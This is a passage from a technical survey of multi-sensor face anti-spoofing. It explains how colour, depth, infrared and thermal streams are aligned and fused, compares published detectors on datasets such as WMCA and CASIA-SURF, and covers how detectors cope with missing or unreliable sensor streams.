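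*A Comprehensive Evaluation on Multi-channel Biometric Face Presentation Attack Detection* (George, Geissbühler and Marcel, 2022) aligns the images from different cameras by reprojection. All cameras first photograph a checkerboard, and software uses the pattern to work out each camera's position, direction and lens distortion. During a recording, two near-infrared cameras measure the distance to the point shown in each pixel. The software locates that point in three-dimensional space, calculates where it appears in every other camera's image, and takes the value there. An ordinary checkerboard would barely show up in a thermal image, so for the WMCA dataset George and colleagues made theirs from materials with different thermal properties and lit it with halogen lamps.

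A program then finds the face and its landmarks in the colour image alone and reuses the coordinates to crop the other streams. This avoids having to find a face in a depth map.

The images must also come from the same moment. In WMCA, the thermal camera records about 15 frames a second, half as many as the other cameras, and pauses about every two seconds to recalibrate. A head moving at 100 mm per second travels about 7 mm in one fifteenth of a second, or 10 pixels at the distance and focal length of the earlier example. George and colleagues' 2019 network can handle small delays if the person hardly moves, but it can't use streams recorded in separate sessions.

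Finally, the streams need comparable scales, because one contains brightness values, another distances and a third temperatures. For infrared images at several wavelengths, the 2022 study divides the vector $x$ of values at each pixel by its length, $\hat{x} = x / \lVert x \rVert$. This cancels out the strength of the light, as the normalised difference does.

### Pixels, embeddings or scores

The simplest approach is to stack the aligned images and feed them to one network, which is called early fusion. In the 2022 study, each pixel has 16 values: three for colour, one each for depth and heat, four for near-infrared and seven for short-wave infrared. The first convolution sums over the streams $m$ as well as over the neighbourhood:

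$$y(p_0) = \sum_m \sum_{p_n \in R} w_m(p_n)\, x_m(p_0 + p_n)$$

Early fusion can learn relations between streams at a single spot, such as a cheek that has the colour of skin but not its water content. Weighting one infrared wavelength by +1 and another by −1, for instance, gives the difference between them, which helps distinguish skin from paper. Early fusion depends heavily on alignment, because with a 5-pixel error the network may compare an eyelid in one stream with an eyebrow in another.

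The streams can also pass through separate networks whose embeddings the detector joins into one long list. What it can learn then depends on the layers that follow. If only a weighted sum follows, it splits into one part per stream:

$$w \cdot [e_1, e_2] + b = w_1 \cdot e_1 + w_2 \cdot e_2 + b$$

A single linear layer applied to the concatenated embeddings of two streams only adds a separate score from each. With a non-linear layer before it, one stream's effect on the decision can depend on the other. For example, a dark patch over the eyes in the thermal image is harmless if the colour embedding indicates ordinary spectacles, but suspicious if it indicates printed eyes. Embeddings keep little information about exact positions, so small alignment errors matter less, but the detector can no longer compare the streams pixel by pixel.

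In score fusion, each stream has its own complete detector, and a final rule combines the scores. Engineers can train, test and replace the detectors independently, but the rule receives only one number per stream. Suppose two signals are always both high or both low on real faces, while on a certain mask one is high and the other low. If each signal is high half the time on both real faces and the mask, the best score either detector can give is an uninformative 0.5. No rule can distinguish the mask from real faces using two scores of 0.5, although a network that receives both signals together could learn to do so.

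### The mean, the minimum and a silicone mask

Suppose an attacker wears a good silicone mask. It looks right in colour and has the shape of a face, but it blocks the heat of the skin underneath. The detectors give it these scores:

| | Colour | Depth | Thermal | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicone mask | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Real user with cold skin | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.30 |

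With a threshold of 0.5, the mean rule accepts the mask because the wrongly high scores from two streams outweigh the correct low score from the third. The minimum rule rejects it because a single low score is enough.

The second row shows a drawback of the minimum, which rejects a real user whom the mean accepts. The user has just come in from the cold, so the thermal camera gives an unusual reading even though it is working properly. If three detectors each reject 1% of real users and their errors are independent, the minimum rejects $1 - 0.99^3$, or about 3%. With five detectors it rejects nearly 5%.

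An operator could lower the minimum rule's threshold to 0.25, which would admit the cold user and still stop this mask. But a mask that had warmed up enough to score 0.27 would also pass. Each rule therefore needs its own threshold, and comparing the rules fairly requires thresholds that reject the same share of real users.

A weighted mean lies between the two. Hsu, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Modal Face Anti-Spoofing with Domain Adaptation*, calculate new weights for every presentation. Their system starts from the plain mean with a threshold of 0.5. It then repeats each stream's prediction several times while randomly switching off parts of the embedding, and measures the variance $v_m$ of the scores. A stream whose score hardly changes gets more weight:

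$$a_m = 1 - \frac{v_m - v_{min}}{v_{max} - v_{min}}, \qquad s = \sum_m \frac{e^{a_m}}{\sum_k e^{a_k}}\, s_m$$

Suppose the mask's variances are 0.010 for colour, 0.006 for depth and 0.002 for thermal. The weights are then 0.19, 0.31 and 0.51, and the combined score falls from 0.60 to 0.45, so the system rejects the mask. But a score with low variance can still be wrong. If the colour and thermal variances are swapped, the combined score rises to 0.73. Hsu and colleagues use these scores to label new recordings for further training, where a confident mistake would train the network on a wrong label.

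### The three levels on the same data

The 2022 study compared all three levels on HQ-WMCA, the dataset with seven short-wave infrared wavelengths. George and colleagues removed borderline attacks, such as wigs and glasses that look like ordinary spectacles. They set the threshold to reject 1% of bona fide presentations in the development data. The test contained only known species, and the ACERs below pool all attacks:

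| Streams | Mean of scores | Joined embeddings | Stacked pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, short-wave infrared | 0.7% | 4.1% | 0.3% |
| Colour, near-infrared | 4.9% | 4.1% | 0.7% |
| Colour, depth | 4.2% | 4.9% | 6.4% |
| Near-infrared, short-wave infrared | 2.1% | 6.1% | 2.7% |
| Depth, thermal | 18.4% | 41.0% | 17.0% |
| All five | 4.1% | 6.9% | 0.0% |

Stacking had a lower error than the mean in seven of the study's ten combinations, the same error in one and a higher error in two. The test part has 182 bona fide recordings, so rejecting one more raises the ACER by 0.27 percentage points. Small gaps, such as the one between 0.3% and 0.7%, are therefore weak evidence, but the gap between 0.0% and 4.1% is much too large to come from one or two recordings.

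Joined embeddings probably did poorly because the networks never adapted to each other. The team trained each network on its own stream, froze it, and gave the joined embeddings to a simple classifier. Designs that train the parts together can do much better.

Stacking also adds few parameters and needs little computation. Going from one input channel to 13 increases the network's parameters from 3.19 to 3.25 million, because only the first layer grows. A competing design based on central difference convolution has a separate branch for each channel, and it grows from 2.32 to 30.12 million parameters. With 13 channels, it needs 617 billion multiplications per presentation, compared with about 5 billion for the stacked network.

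### Shared face-recognition layers

The network that George and colleagues published in 2019 joins embeddings. Its main problem was a lack of data, since WMCA is too small to train a deep network from scratch for every sensor. The team therefore started from LightCNN, a 29-layer network already trained to recognise faces. The detector works as follows:

1. Software aligns the four streams, converts the colour image to greyscale, and crops every face to 128 by 128 pixels.
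2. Each stream passes through its own copy of LightCNN. The upper layers are identical in all four copies, and training leaves them unchanged.
3. Training adjusts only the lowest layers of the depth, infrared and thermal copies, so that the shared upper layers can process these unfamiliar images. The greyscale copy stays as it was.
4. Each copy outputs an embedding of 256 numbers. The detector joins the four into a list of 1,024.
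5. A layer with ten outputs and then a layer with one turn this list into the liveness score. The layer of ten allows the streams to interact.

The ACER depended heavily on how many layers were trained. It was 1.44% when the team trained only the two final layers, and 0.3% when they also trained the first convolution and the first block after it. With six or more groups of layers trained, it was about 50%, because the detector accepted nearly every attack. George and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the network memorised its training examples. But the detector also accepted the attacks in the development data, so the training itself may have failed.

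The detector had an ACER of 0.3%, accepting 0.6% of attacks and rejecting no bona fide presentations. All the attacks it missed used disguise glasses, and it detected 90.8% of attacks of that type. The best score-fusion baseline, which averaged the scores of four classifiers with hand-designed features, had an ACER of 3.44%. The detector and the baseline differ in both features and fusion, so much of the gap may be due to the detector's learned features.

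### Reweighting with squeeze-and-excitation

Joining treats every feature alike, even when a sensor delivers a poor image. The baseline network published with CASIA-SURF instead adjusts the strength of its features for each presentation, using a method called squeeze-and-excitation. The colour, depth and infrared images first pass through separate convolutional layers, which produce many feature maps per stream. The squeeze step averages each map $u_c$, of height $H$ and width $W$, into one number. The excitation step sends these averages through two small layers, with weights $W_1$ and $W_2$, which output a factor between 0 and 1 for every map:

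$$z_c = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j} u_c(i,j), \qquad g = \sigma\big(W_2 \max(0, W_1 z)\big), \qquad \tilde{u}_c = g_c\, u_c$$

Suppose one map in the depth stream responds to the raised shape of the nose and another responds mostly to sensor noise. After training, the network might multiply the first by 0.9 and the second by 0.1, which nearly removes the noisy map. The network then joins the reweighted maps from all three streams and processes them in shared layers.

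This happens midway through the network, where the maps still have a height and width, so the shared layers can compare streams region by region. Each factor applies to a whole map, though, so it can't suppress a depth reading at the edge of a mask while keeping the same feature at the nose. Each stream also calculates its factors from its own maps, before the network combines the streams, so a clean but misleading colour image can keep its full strength at this step, whatever the infrared image contains.

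### Cross-modal focal loss

Training several streams together can also lead one of them to rely on accidental regularities, such as the background. This can happen when a printed photo is so sharp that its colour image contains no trace of the attack, because the ordinary loss still penalises the colour branch for missing it. George and Marcel's cross-modal focal loss of 2021 reduces that penalty when the other stream already classifies the sample correctly.

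Their network has a colour branch, a depth branch and a joint branch, each with its own output. Hsu and colleagues class it as late fusion with several outputs. Let $p$ be the probability that the colour branch assigns to the correct answer, and $q$ the probability that the depth branch assigns to it. The loss for the colour branch is

$$L(p,q) = -\alpha\,(1-w)^{\gamma} \ln p, \qquad w = q \cdot \frac{2pq}{p+q}$$

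The fraction is the harmonic mean of $p$ and $q$, which is small if either of them is small. The constant $\gamma$ sets how strongly the discount works, and $\alpha$ scales the whole loss. The table uses $\alpha = 1$ and $\gamma = 3$:

| Colour, $p$ | Depth, $q$ | Ordinary loss | $w$ | Cross-modal focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.95 | 1.20 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.20 | 0.05 | 1.04 |
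| 0.01 | 0.95 | 4.61 | 0.02 | 4.35 |

In the first row, the depth branch detects the attack, so the colour branch's loss is less than a fifth of its ordinary value. In the second row, both branches fail, and the colour branch keeps almost its full loss. The formula includes the harmonic mean to handle cases like the last row, where the colour branch is confidently wrong and its loss is barely reduced even though the depth branch is right.

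The depth branch has the same loss with $p$ and $q$ exchanged. The total adds the ordinary cross-entropy of the joint branch:

$$L_{total} = (1-\lambda)\,L_{joint} + \lambda\,[L(p,q) + L(q,p)]$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the joint branch and the single branches. The formula is used only during training because it requires the correct answer. It changes what each branch learns but adds no computation when someone unlocks a phone.

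### Cross-attention

A transformer divides an image into patches and gives each one an embedding. At 224 by 224 pixels, patches of 16 by 16 produce 196 embeddings per stream. With cross-attention, every patch of one stream can draw on every patch of another. To update a colour patch $i$ from the depth stream, the network calculates a query $q_i$ from the colour patch, and a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$ from each depth patch $j$, all with learned weights. The query and the keys determine how much each depth patch contributes:

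$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_n e^{\,q_i \cdot k_n/\sqrt{d}}}, \qquad c_i' = c_i + \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $c_i$ and $c_i'$ are the colour embedding before and after the update, and $d$ is the number of values in each key. If there were only two depth patches, with exponents of 2 and 0, they would contribute 88% and 12%.

Stacked convolution can combine only neighbouring pixels in its first layer, whereas cross-attention can directly combine a colour patch at the mouth with a depth patch at the nose. It can also use an adjacent depth patch if the streams are slightly misaligned. However, two streams of 196 patches each require 38,416 contributions in each direction, and three streams form six such directed pairs.

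FM-ViT and MA-ViT are two detectors of this type. According to *Multi-Modal Face Anti-Spoofing via Cross-Modal Feature Transitions*, FM-ViT uses cross-attention to fuse features from different sensors, and MA-ViT uses it to extract features that don't depend on the sensor. Their ACERs on CASIA-SURF are 0.45% and 0.80%, compared with 1.6% for a hybrid of convolution and fully connected layers. These figures don't isolate the effect of attention, because the networks differ in other ways too, and they cover only attacks made of paper.

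### Adding embeddings of equal length

FMA-Net, the 2026 detector by Gao and colleagues that compares images with learned descriptions, has a simpler rule. (It also has a cross-attention step, but this combines global and local features within a stream.) One image network turns each stream $j$ into an embedding $F_j$. The detector scales every embedding to length 1 and adds them up:

$$F = \sum_j \frac{F_j}{\lVert F_j \rVert}$$

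It then multiplies the sum by the embedding $\hat{w}_i$ of each description, which also has length 1. The product of two embeddings of length 1 is their cosine similarity, so the score for class $i$ is a sum of similarities:

$$\hat{w}_i \cdot F = \sum_j \cos(\hat{w}_i, F_j)$$

The scaling limits each stream's contribution to at most 1. Without it, a stream whose embedding was ten times as long as the others would have ten times the influence.

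In an invented example, an attack has these similarities:

| | Colour | Depth | Infrared | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bona fide | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Spoof | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.85 |

Colour and depth favour "bona fide", but only by 0.03 and 0.02. Infrared favours "spoof" by 0.11, so "spoof" has the higher total similarity. If the detector had first turned each stream's similarities into a score, with a temperature of 0.01, the scores would have been 0.95, 0.88 and nearly 0. Their mean is 0.61, so the detector would have accepted the attack. A score can't fall below 0, which limits how much one stream can lower the mean, whereas a sum of similarities preserves the full size of each stream's margin.

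The rule is still a sum with one term per stream, though, so the last step can't learn that a depth reading matters only in combination with a certain colour reading. The model can learn such a relation only through the training of the shared image network and the descriptions. A missing stream adds nothing to the sum, although Gao and colleagues prefer to replace it with an image generated from the colour stream.

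### Learning the transitions between streams

The network in the 2025 work on cross-modal feature transitions, CTNet, uses the relation between streams as evidence in its own right. A transition is the difference between two embeddings of the same presentation:

$$f_{a \to b} = f_b - f_a$$

The idea is that the transition from, say, colour to depth should be similar for all real faces but different for attacks. The 2025 study tested this on embeddings extracted from the CeFA dataset with a general image network. Transitions of real faces correlated more with each other than with those of attacks. The difference was clear for the two transitions that involve depth, but slight for the one between colour and infrared.

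During training, CTNet keeps a running average of the real faces' embeddings in each stream, called a prototype and written $\bar{f}$. It pulls the transitions of real faces towards the transitions between the prototypes and pushes those of attacks away. An invented example with embeddings of three numbers shows what subtraction contributes:

| | Colour | Depth | Transition | Correlation with prototype |
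|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | (1, 2, 3) | (3, 2, 4) | (2, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Real user | (2, 2, 5) | (4, 2, 6) | (2, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Attack | (1, 2, 3) | (2, 3, 2) | (1, 1, −1) | 0 |

The real user's embeddings differ from the prototypes by the same amounts in both streams, so the differences cancel. The attack matches the colour prototype perfectly and can be detected only by its transition. The UiAs detector, which uses radar and sound, subtracts one embedding from another for a similar reason.

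The final score combines the transitions with the distance of each embedding from its prototype:

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{a \to b}\big(1 - r(\bar{f}_{a \to b}, f_{a \to b})\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_m \big(1 - \cos(\bar{f}_m, f_m)\big)$$

In this formula, $r$ is the Pearson correlation, and a higher $S$ means a more likely attack. The study trained the network on CASIA-SURF and CeFA, tested it on WMCA, and varied which transitions it used. The ACER was 19.82% with only colour to infrared, 18.90% with only colour to depth, 17.92% with only infrared to depth, and 16.51% with all three. The ranking fits the correlations in CeFA. Transitions alone outperformed distances alone, and equal weights worked best. But the study chose these weights on the same test that produced the 16.51%, so that figure is somewhat optimistic.

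### When an added stream helps

An ablation removes one part of a system and measures the change. When George and colleagues removed the thermal stream from their 2019 network and retrained it, the share of accepted attacks rose from 0.6% to 2.07%. Both versions did better than any single stream. This puts later designs in perspective:

| Detector | Streams | ACER on WMCA, known attacks |
|---|---|---|
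| George and colleagues, 2019 | Greyscale, depth, infrared, thermal | 0.30% |
| George and colleagues, 2019 | Greyscale, depth, infrared | 1.04% |
| Cross-modal focal loss | Colour, depth | 1.70% |
| CTNet | Colour, depth, infrared | 0.98% |
| FMA-Net | Colour, depth, infrared | 0.66% |

The studies don't all set their thresholds the same way, so small differences in error mean little. Still, adding a thermal camera to the 2019 network lowered the error more than switching to either of the newer three-stream designs.

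A further stream doesn't always help. The 2022 study added one sensor at a time to colour and repeated the test with three kinds of detector. The figures are again ACERs on known attacks:

| Streams | Stacked network | Haralick features | Separate branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour alone | 4.6% | 16.1% | 12.7% |
| With depth | 6.4% | 18.8% | 11.2% |
| With thermal | 6.9% | 10.4% | 11.0% |
| With near-infrared | 0.7% | 11.6% | 6.0% |
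| With short-wave infrared | 0.3% | 2.5% | Not tested |

Near-infrared data reduced the error of all three detectors, and short-wave infrared data reduced the error of both detectors tested with it. Depth and thermal data reduced error for some detectors and increased it for others. George and colleagues point out that redundant channels can encourage overfitting, especially when training data are scarce.

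Chance may also explain why adding depth raised the error from 4.6% to 6.4%. The same study repeated its tests with images of lower resolution. Halving the resolution should hardly matter, because the faces were still larger than the 224 by 224 pixels that the network receives. Yet the error of the stacked network with depth and thermal rose from 17.0% to 45.8%, while that of colour alone fell from 4.6% to 3.2%. Because the error varied this much, the smaller rise with depth is not convincing evidence of harm. The evidence that short-wave infrared helps is much stronger. Together with colour, it kept the error at or below 1.1% at all eight resolutions, while the error of colour alone ranged from 3.2% to 16.9%.

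The benefit also depends on the type of attack. When short-wave infrared was added to colour, the ACER fell from 14.8% to 0.0% for disguises but rose from 0.6% to 2.0% for impersonation attacks. A few rejected users could account for that rise.

More wavelengths from the same camera added little. Averaged over three tests, colour with all seven short-wave wavelengths had an ACER of 0.7%, the same as colour with 1,450 nanometres alone. With near-infrared, 735 nanometres alone did better than all four wavelengths together, at 1.7% against 2.7%. These results matter to buyers because the study's short-wave camera cost about $31,500, while its colour camera cost $1,300.

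In all these ablations, the researchers retrained the detector for each set of streams. Withholding a stream only during the test measures something else, namely how much a finished detector has come to rely on it. The 2025 study lists such results for CASIA-SURF and CeFA, including two earlier detectors, MMDG and a 2023 baseline labelled V:

| Streams in the test | CTNet | MMDG | V |
|---|---|---|---|
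| Colour | 5.79% | 13.48% | 10.81% |
| Colour, depth | 1.33% | 13.45% | 1.44% |
| Colour, infrared | 4.71% | 13.46% | 26.34% |
| Colour, depth, infrared | 1.17% | 13.44% | 3.82% |

Depth greatly reduced the errors of CTNet and V. Infrared slightly reduced CTNet's errors but increased V's, with or without depth. MMDG had nearly the same error in every row, which suggests that it relied almost entirely on colour in this test. When a stream is absent, CTNet substitutes features predicted from the colour image, so its figures are not a pure ablation.

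## What happens when a stream is missing or unreliable

A detector trained on colour, depth and infrared images often has to work without one of them. Many phones have only a colour camera, and sensors also fail in ordinary use. Sunlight contains a lot of near-infrared light, which can make the dots projected by a structured-light camera too faint to detect. Suppose the dots add 20 units of brightness to the skin. Indoors, where the skin already reflects 10 units of infrared, the dots are three times as bright as the skin around them. In sunlight, where it reflects 1,000 units, they are only 2% brighter. Glossy spectacles can also reflect the dots away from the camera. Thermal cameras can have gaps too, and the one used for WMCA regularly pauses to recalibrate.

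Software can easily detect a missing stream, but a depth map spoiled by sunlight is harder to handle because nothing marks it as unreliable.

A manufacturer could train a separate detector for every combination of sensors, or one detector for all of them. *Flexible-Modal Face Anti-Spoofing* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches. The separate transformer models for four combinations had 362 million parameters in total, compared with 97 million for the single transformer model. But the single model needed about 50% more computation across the four cases, because it ran all three branches even when some of them received no input.

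### Filling the gap with zeros

The simplest remedy is to replace the missing image with zeros. Whether this works depends on how much the detector relies on that stream. Suppose the last layer computes $z = 0.5c + 4d$, where $c$ and $d$ are a colour and a depth feature, each +1 for a real face and −1 for an attack. The liveness scores are then:

| | Real user | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Depth available | 0.99 | 0.01 |
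| Depth missing, $d = 0$ | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Depth missing, $d = -1$ | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The result in the last row can occur because the zeros enter the network as an image, not as a feature. A blank depth map shows no facial shape, much like the depth map of a flat photograph, so the depth branch may treat it as an attack and cause the detector to reject the real user.

Training tends to produce such lopsided weights. For the cross-entropy loss, the slope with respect to $z$ is

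$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = s - y$$

and the change to every weight is proportional to it. For a real face, the slope is −0.5 at the start of training, when the score is 0.5. Once the depth feature alone raises the score to 0.98, the slope is only −0.02, for the colour branch as well. The colour branch then almost stops learning, however poor it still is.

Yu and colleagues measured the damage on CASIA-SURF and CeFA. They trained a transformer on all three streams and filled the missing ones with zeros in the test. The figures are ACERs:

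| Streams in the test | Separate models | One model, zeros | One model, random dropping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 10.81% | 20.33% | 7.87% |
| Colour, depth | 1.44% | 2.50% | 2.59% |
| Colour, infrared | 26.34% | 29.51% | 9.06% |
| Colour, depth, infrared | 3.82% | 3.82% | 4.97% |

The single model did slightly better without infrared than with all the streams, but its error rose to 29.51% without depth. With colour alone, it had nearly twice the error of a model trained without depth data. The benchmark reset the threshold for each combination of streams, using development data with the same streams missing, so a phone that kept its old threshold could do worse.

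The figures for separate models are identical to those for the baseline labelled V in the 2025 comparison with CTNet. V's results in that comparison therefore came from four detectors, each trained for its own streams, and don't show how well a single trained detector works when a stream is missing.

### Dropping streams during training

The last column shows the effect of a simple improvement. Depth or infrared images are randomly replaced with zeros during training, so the network can't lower its loss through depth alone and has to learn from colour too. This reduced the ACER with colour alone from 20.33% to 7.87%, but raised the ACER with all three streams from 3.82% to 4.97%. An ACER of 7.87% is still poor for a bank. At a threshold that lets 0.1% of attacks pass, the detector accepted only 40.73% of real users.

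Random dropping doesn't help every network. It raised the error of a network based on central difference convolution from 32.69% to 36.49% with colour alone. When Yu and colleagues tested on WMCA instead, dropping helped the transformer that joined its features but harmed the version with cross-attention. That version's error with all three streams rose from 20.87% to 33.59%.

A refinement trains the network to give the same answer with and without a stream. Yu, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Prompt Flexible-Modal Face Anti-Spoofing*, pass each recording through the network twice, once complete and once with a stream set to zero. An extra loss rewards similarity between the two embeddings:

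$$L_{missing} = -\cos(e_{partial},\, e_{complete})$$

This loss treats $e_{complete}$ as a fixed target, because otherwise the network could make the two embeddings agree by discarding what depth and infrared contribute. The detector, VP-FAS, keeps a pretrained transformer unchanged and trains only 3.6% as many parameters as the whole model has. It can also train on recordings that lack a stream, which matters because most existing face recordings are in colour only.

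### Transformers that accept any combination

A transformer doesn't need zeros in place of a missing stream, because it can process a list of patch embeddings of any length, such as 588 for three streams of 196 patches each, or 196 for one stream. Modality-agnostic designs also try to make the embeddings comparable, so that later layers can use them whichever sensor they came from. MA-ViT does this with a modified attention step, according to *Multi-Modal Face Anti-Spoofing via Cross-Modal Feature Transitions*.

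This makes a missing stream less disruptive, but it could discard useful evidence. For example, a screen's dark appearance is specific to infrared, and it is the reason to buy an infrared camera.

### Suppressing uncertain patches

The remedies so far deal with absent streams. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Suppress and Rebalance*, also consider streams that are present but misleading, for instance because the depth camera differs from the one used in training. They trained detectors on three of four datasets, tested on the fourth, and averaged over the four rotations. The figures are half total error rates, which average the two kinds of error:

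| Missing in the test | SSAN | Plain transformer | MMDG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.15% | 35.16% | 19.25% |
| Depth | 36.77% | 40.04% | 24.89% |
| Infrared | 41.20% | 36.77% | 23.39% |
| Both | 33.52% | 36.20% | 25.26% |

SSAN, a method designed for colour images that Lin and colleagues extended to three streams, did better when both extra streams were missing than when either one was missing alone. So did the plain transformer. They conclude that the remaining extra stream was giving the detector unreliable information.

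Their own detector, MMDG, estimates how reliable each patch is. It uses the same kind of random switching-off as Hsu and colleagues, but measures the variance $u_i$ of each patch's embedding instead of the variance of a stream's score. The streams then exchange information by cross-attention. In the depth branch, a colour patch $i$ supplies the query $q_i$ and the depth patches $j$ supply the keys $k_j$. When the colour patch is uncertain, MMDG shrinks the exponents that set each depth patch's contribution:

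$$x_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\; e^{-r u_i}$$

The constant $r$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the earlier example, two depth patches with exponents of 2 and 0 contributed 88% and 12%. If the colour patch is so uncertain that the last factor is 0.1, the exponents become 0.2 and 0 and the contributions become 55% and 45%, so the colour patch has lost most of its influence over how the depth patches are weighted. MMDG also prevents depth and infrared from exchanging information directly, because they vary most between cameras.

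### Balancing how fast the streams learn

The second part of MMDG addresses the lopsided training. It treats a stream as fast if its embeddings already cluster well, with real faces in one group and the attacks from each dataset in a group of their own. For the shared layers, each stream produces its own gradient, a list of numbers that describes how its loss depends on the weights. Let $g_s$ be the gradient of the slower stream and $g_f$ that of the faster one. The method splits $g_f$ into a part along $g_s$ and a part at right angles to it:

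$$g_f^{\parallel} = \frac{g_s \cdot g_f}{\lVert g_s \rVert^2}\, g_s, \qquad g_f^{\perp} = g_f - g_f^{\parallel}$$

Training uses $g_s + U g_f^{\parallel}$ if the two gradients broadly agree and $g_s + U g_f^{\perp}$ if they conflict. The factor $U$ is smaller when the faster stream is uncertain.

With $U = 1$ and a slow gradient of $(1, 0)$, the method works as follows:

| Fast gradient | Plain sum | Balanced |
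|---|---|---|
| (3, 4), agrees | (4, 4) | (4, 0) |
| (−3, 4), conflicts | (−2, 4) | (1, 4) |

In the second row, the first number in the plain sum has the wrong sign, so the plain sum would undo the slower stream's progress. The balanced version keeps it.

MMDG had the lowest error of all ten methods in each of the four conditions. Much of its accuracy depends on the uncertainty estimates, since removing them from both parts of the system raised the average error with all streams from 19.48% to 28.40%. But the estimates measure how stable an answer is, and a network can give a stable but wrong answer for a camera that was not in its training data. With colour alone, the average error was still about 25%.

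### Adapting to recordings without labels

Hsu and colleagues adapt a trained detector to a new camera using unlabelled recordings from it. When a stream is missing, small networks predict its features from the other streams. They predict infrared from colour, and depth from colour and, where available, infrared. When the real stream is present, the system averages its features with the predicted ones.

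The detector then labels the new recordings itself, with the uncertainty-weighted average of its stream scores, and trains on these pseudo-labels. Because some labels will be wrong, the system first makes a trial update on one batch and compares the loss on the next batch before and after. It weights the actual update by

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\!\left(1 + e^{\,\beta (L_{before} - L_{after})}\right), \qquad \beta = 500$$

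If the loss falls by 0.1, $\alpha$ is 0.1. If the loss rises by 0.1, $\alpha$ is practically zero, and the detector hardly changes.

Both safeguards helped when Hsu and colleagues adapted a detector to WMCA. With all streams present, the half total error rate was 8.61%, compared with 18.18% when plain averaging produced the labels and 12.07% without the stability weight. With depth and infrared missing, it was 18.90%, compared with 23.82% and 23.46%. However, the stability check can miss consistent errors because the detector also produces the labels for the next batch. If it mistakes every mask of a new kind for a face, the labels in both batches will be wrong in the same way, and the check won't detect the error.

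On Lin and colleagues' benchmark, the adapted detector had an average error of 12.61% with all streams and 21.55% with colour alone. MMDG's errors were higher, at 19.25% and 25.26%, but it received no recordings from the test dataset, so the comparison mainly shows how much those recordings help.

### Estimating the missing image

FMA-Net goes further and generates the missing image itself. Gao and colleagues start from Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures by removing noise step by step, and retrain part of it on pairs of images of the same presentation:

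1. A fixed encoder compresses the real infrared or depth image into a shorter list of numbers, $z_0$, and does the same with the colour image.
2. The program adds random noise $\epsilon$ to the infrared or depth list, giving $z_t = a_t z_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$. At later steps $t$, the share of noise $\sigma_t$ is larger and the share of image $a_t$ smaller.
3. A network receives $z_t$, the step, the compressed colour image and an instruction such as "Transform this image into infrared." It learns to predict $\epsilon$. With $a_t = 0.6$ and $\sigma_t = 0.8$, a value of 0.5 and noise of 1 give 1.1. A network that predicts the noise correctly can recover $(1.1 - 0.8)/0.6 = 0.5$.
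4. In use, no infrared image exists, so the process starts from pure noise and removes it in stages, guided by the colour image. A decoder turns the result into an infrared image.

Gao and colleagues then freeze this translator and train the detector on a mixture of real and estimated images. The detector adds the images' embeddings together. Estimated images may have a telltale texture, so the detector could behave differently on them. To prevent this, a small extra network, the discriminator, classifies each embedding as coming from a real or an estimated image. Training improves the discriminator, but reverses the sign of its gradient before passing it to the detector's trainable image layers. This changes those layers so that real and estimated images are harder to tell apart, while the ordinary loss keeps genuine faces and attacks separate.

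The WMCA tests removed each auxiliary stream with a probability of 70% or 100%. The figures are ACERs:

| Missing stream | FMA-Net, 70% | VP-FAS, 70% | FMA-Net, 100% | Best other, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 2.15% | 3.67% | 2.55% | 2.15% |
| Infrared | 2.78% | 3.91% | 1.70% | 1.45% |
| Both, in the same recordings | 3.88% | 4.54% | 5.23% | 5.99% |
| Both, independently | 4.05% | 4.83% | 5.23% | 5.99% |

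At a 70% missing rate, the mean error is 3.22% for FMA-Net and 4.24% for VP-FAS. At 100%, FMA-Net has the best result only when both streams are missing. When only infrared is missing, MA-ViT does better, with an error of 1.45%.

The drop from 5.99% to 5.23% reflects FMA-Net's facial adapter and alignment, not translation. The 5.99% is the result for CoOp, a method that learns text descriptions, and the same number appears in FMA-Net's ablation for a version that has learned descriptions and estimated images but lacks those two parts. Another test varied how many of the incomplete recordings received estimated images, and error generally fell as the share rose. But the detector had trained with estimated images, so removing them also gave it unfamiliar input.

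Alignment was less effective across datasets, reducing the error in only three of 14 comparisons between WMCA and PADISI-Face. With colour alone, a detector trained on WMCA had an ACER of 10.61% on PADISI-Face without alignment and 21.75% with it. For a detector trained on PADISI-Face and tested on WMCA, alignment lowered the error from 18.82% to 16.99%. One explanation Gao and colleagues offer is that the translator reproduces the look of the infrared camera it was trained on. Alignment to that camera may then suppress features that would have exposed attacks in the other dataset.

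### Why an estimated image is not a second witness

An infrared camera can reveal that a face is shown on a screen even when the colour image looks perfect, but an infrared image computed from that colour image can't. If a real face and a replay produced exactly the same colour image, the model computing the infrared image would receive the same input in both cases, and any difference between its outputs would be random noise unrelated to whether the face was real.

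Information theory states this as the data-processing inequality: processing data can't add information about where the data came from. Let $Y$ be the true answer, $X$ the colour image, and $\hat{I}$ the infrared image computed from it. The mutual information between two quantities measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Here,

$$\text{information}(Y;\, X, \hat{I}) = \text{information}(Y;\, X)$$

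An infrared image estimated from the colour image may add less protection than a real one, because both detectors then depend on the same colour pixels and can fail together. Suppose a mask gets past a colour detector in 10% of presentations and a real infrared detector in 10%, independently. It gets past both in 1%. If the infrared image is estimated, the mask could get past both in as many as 10%.

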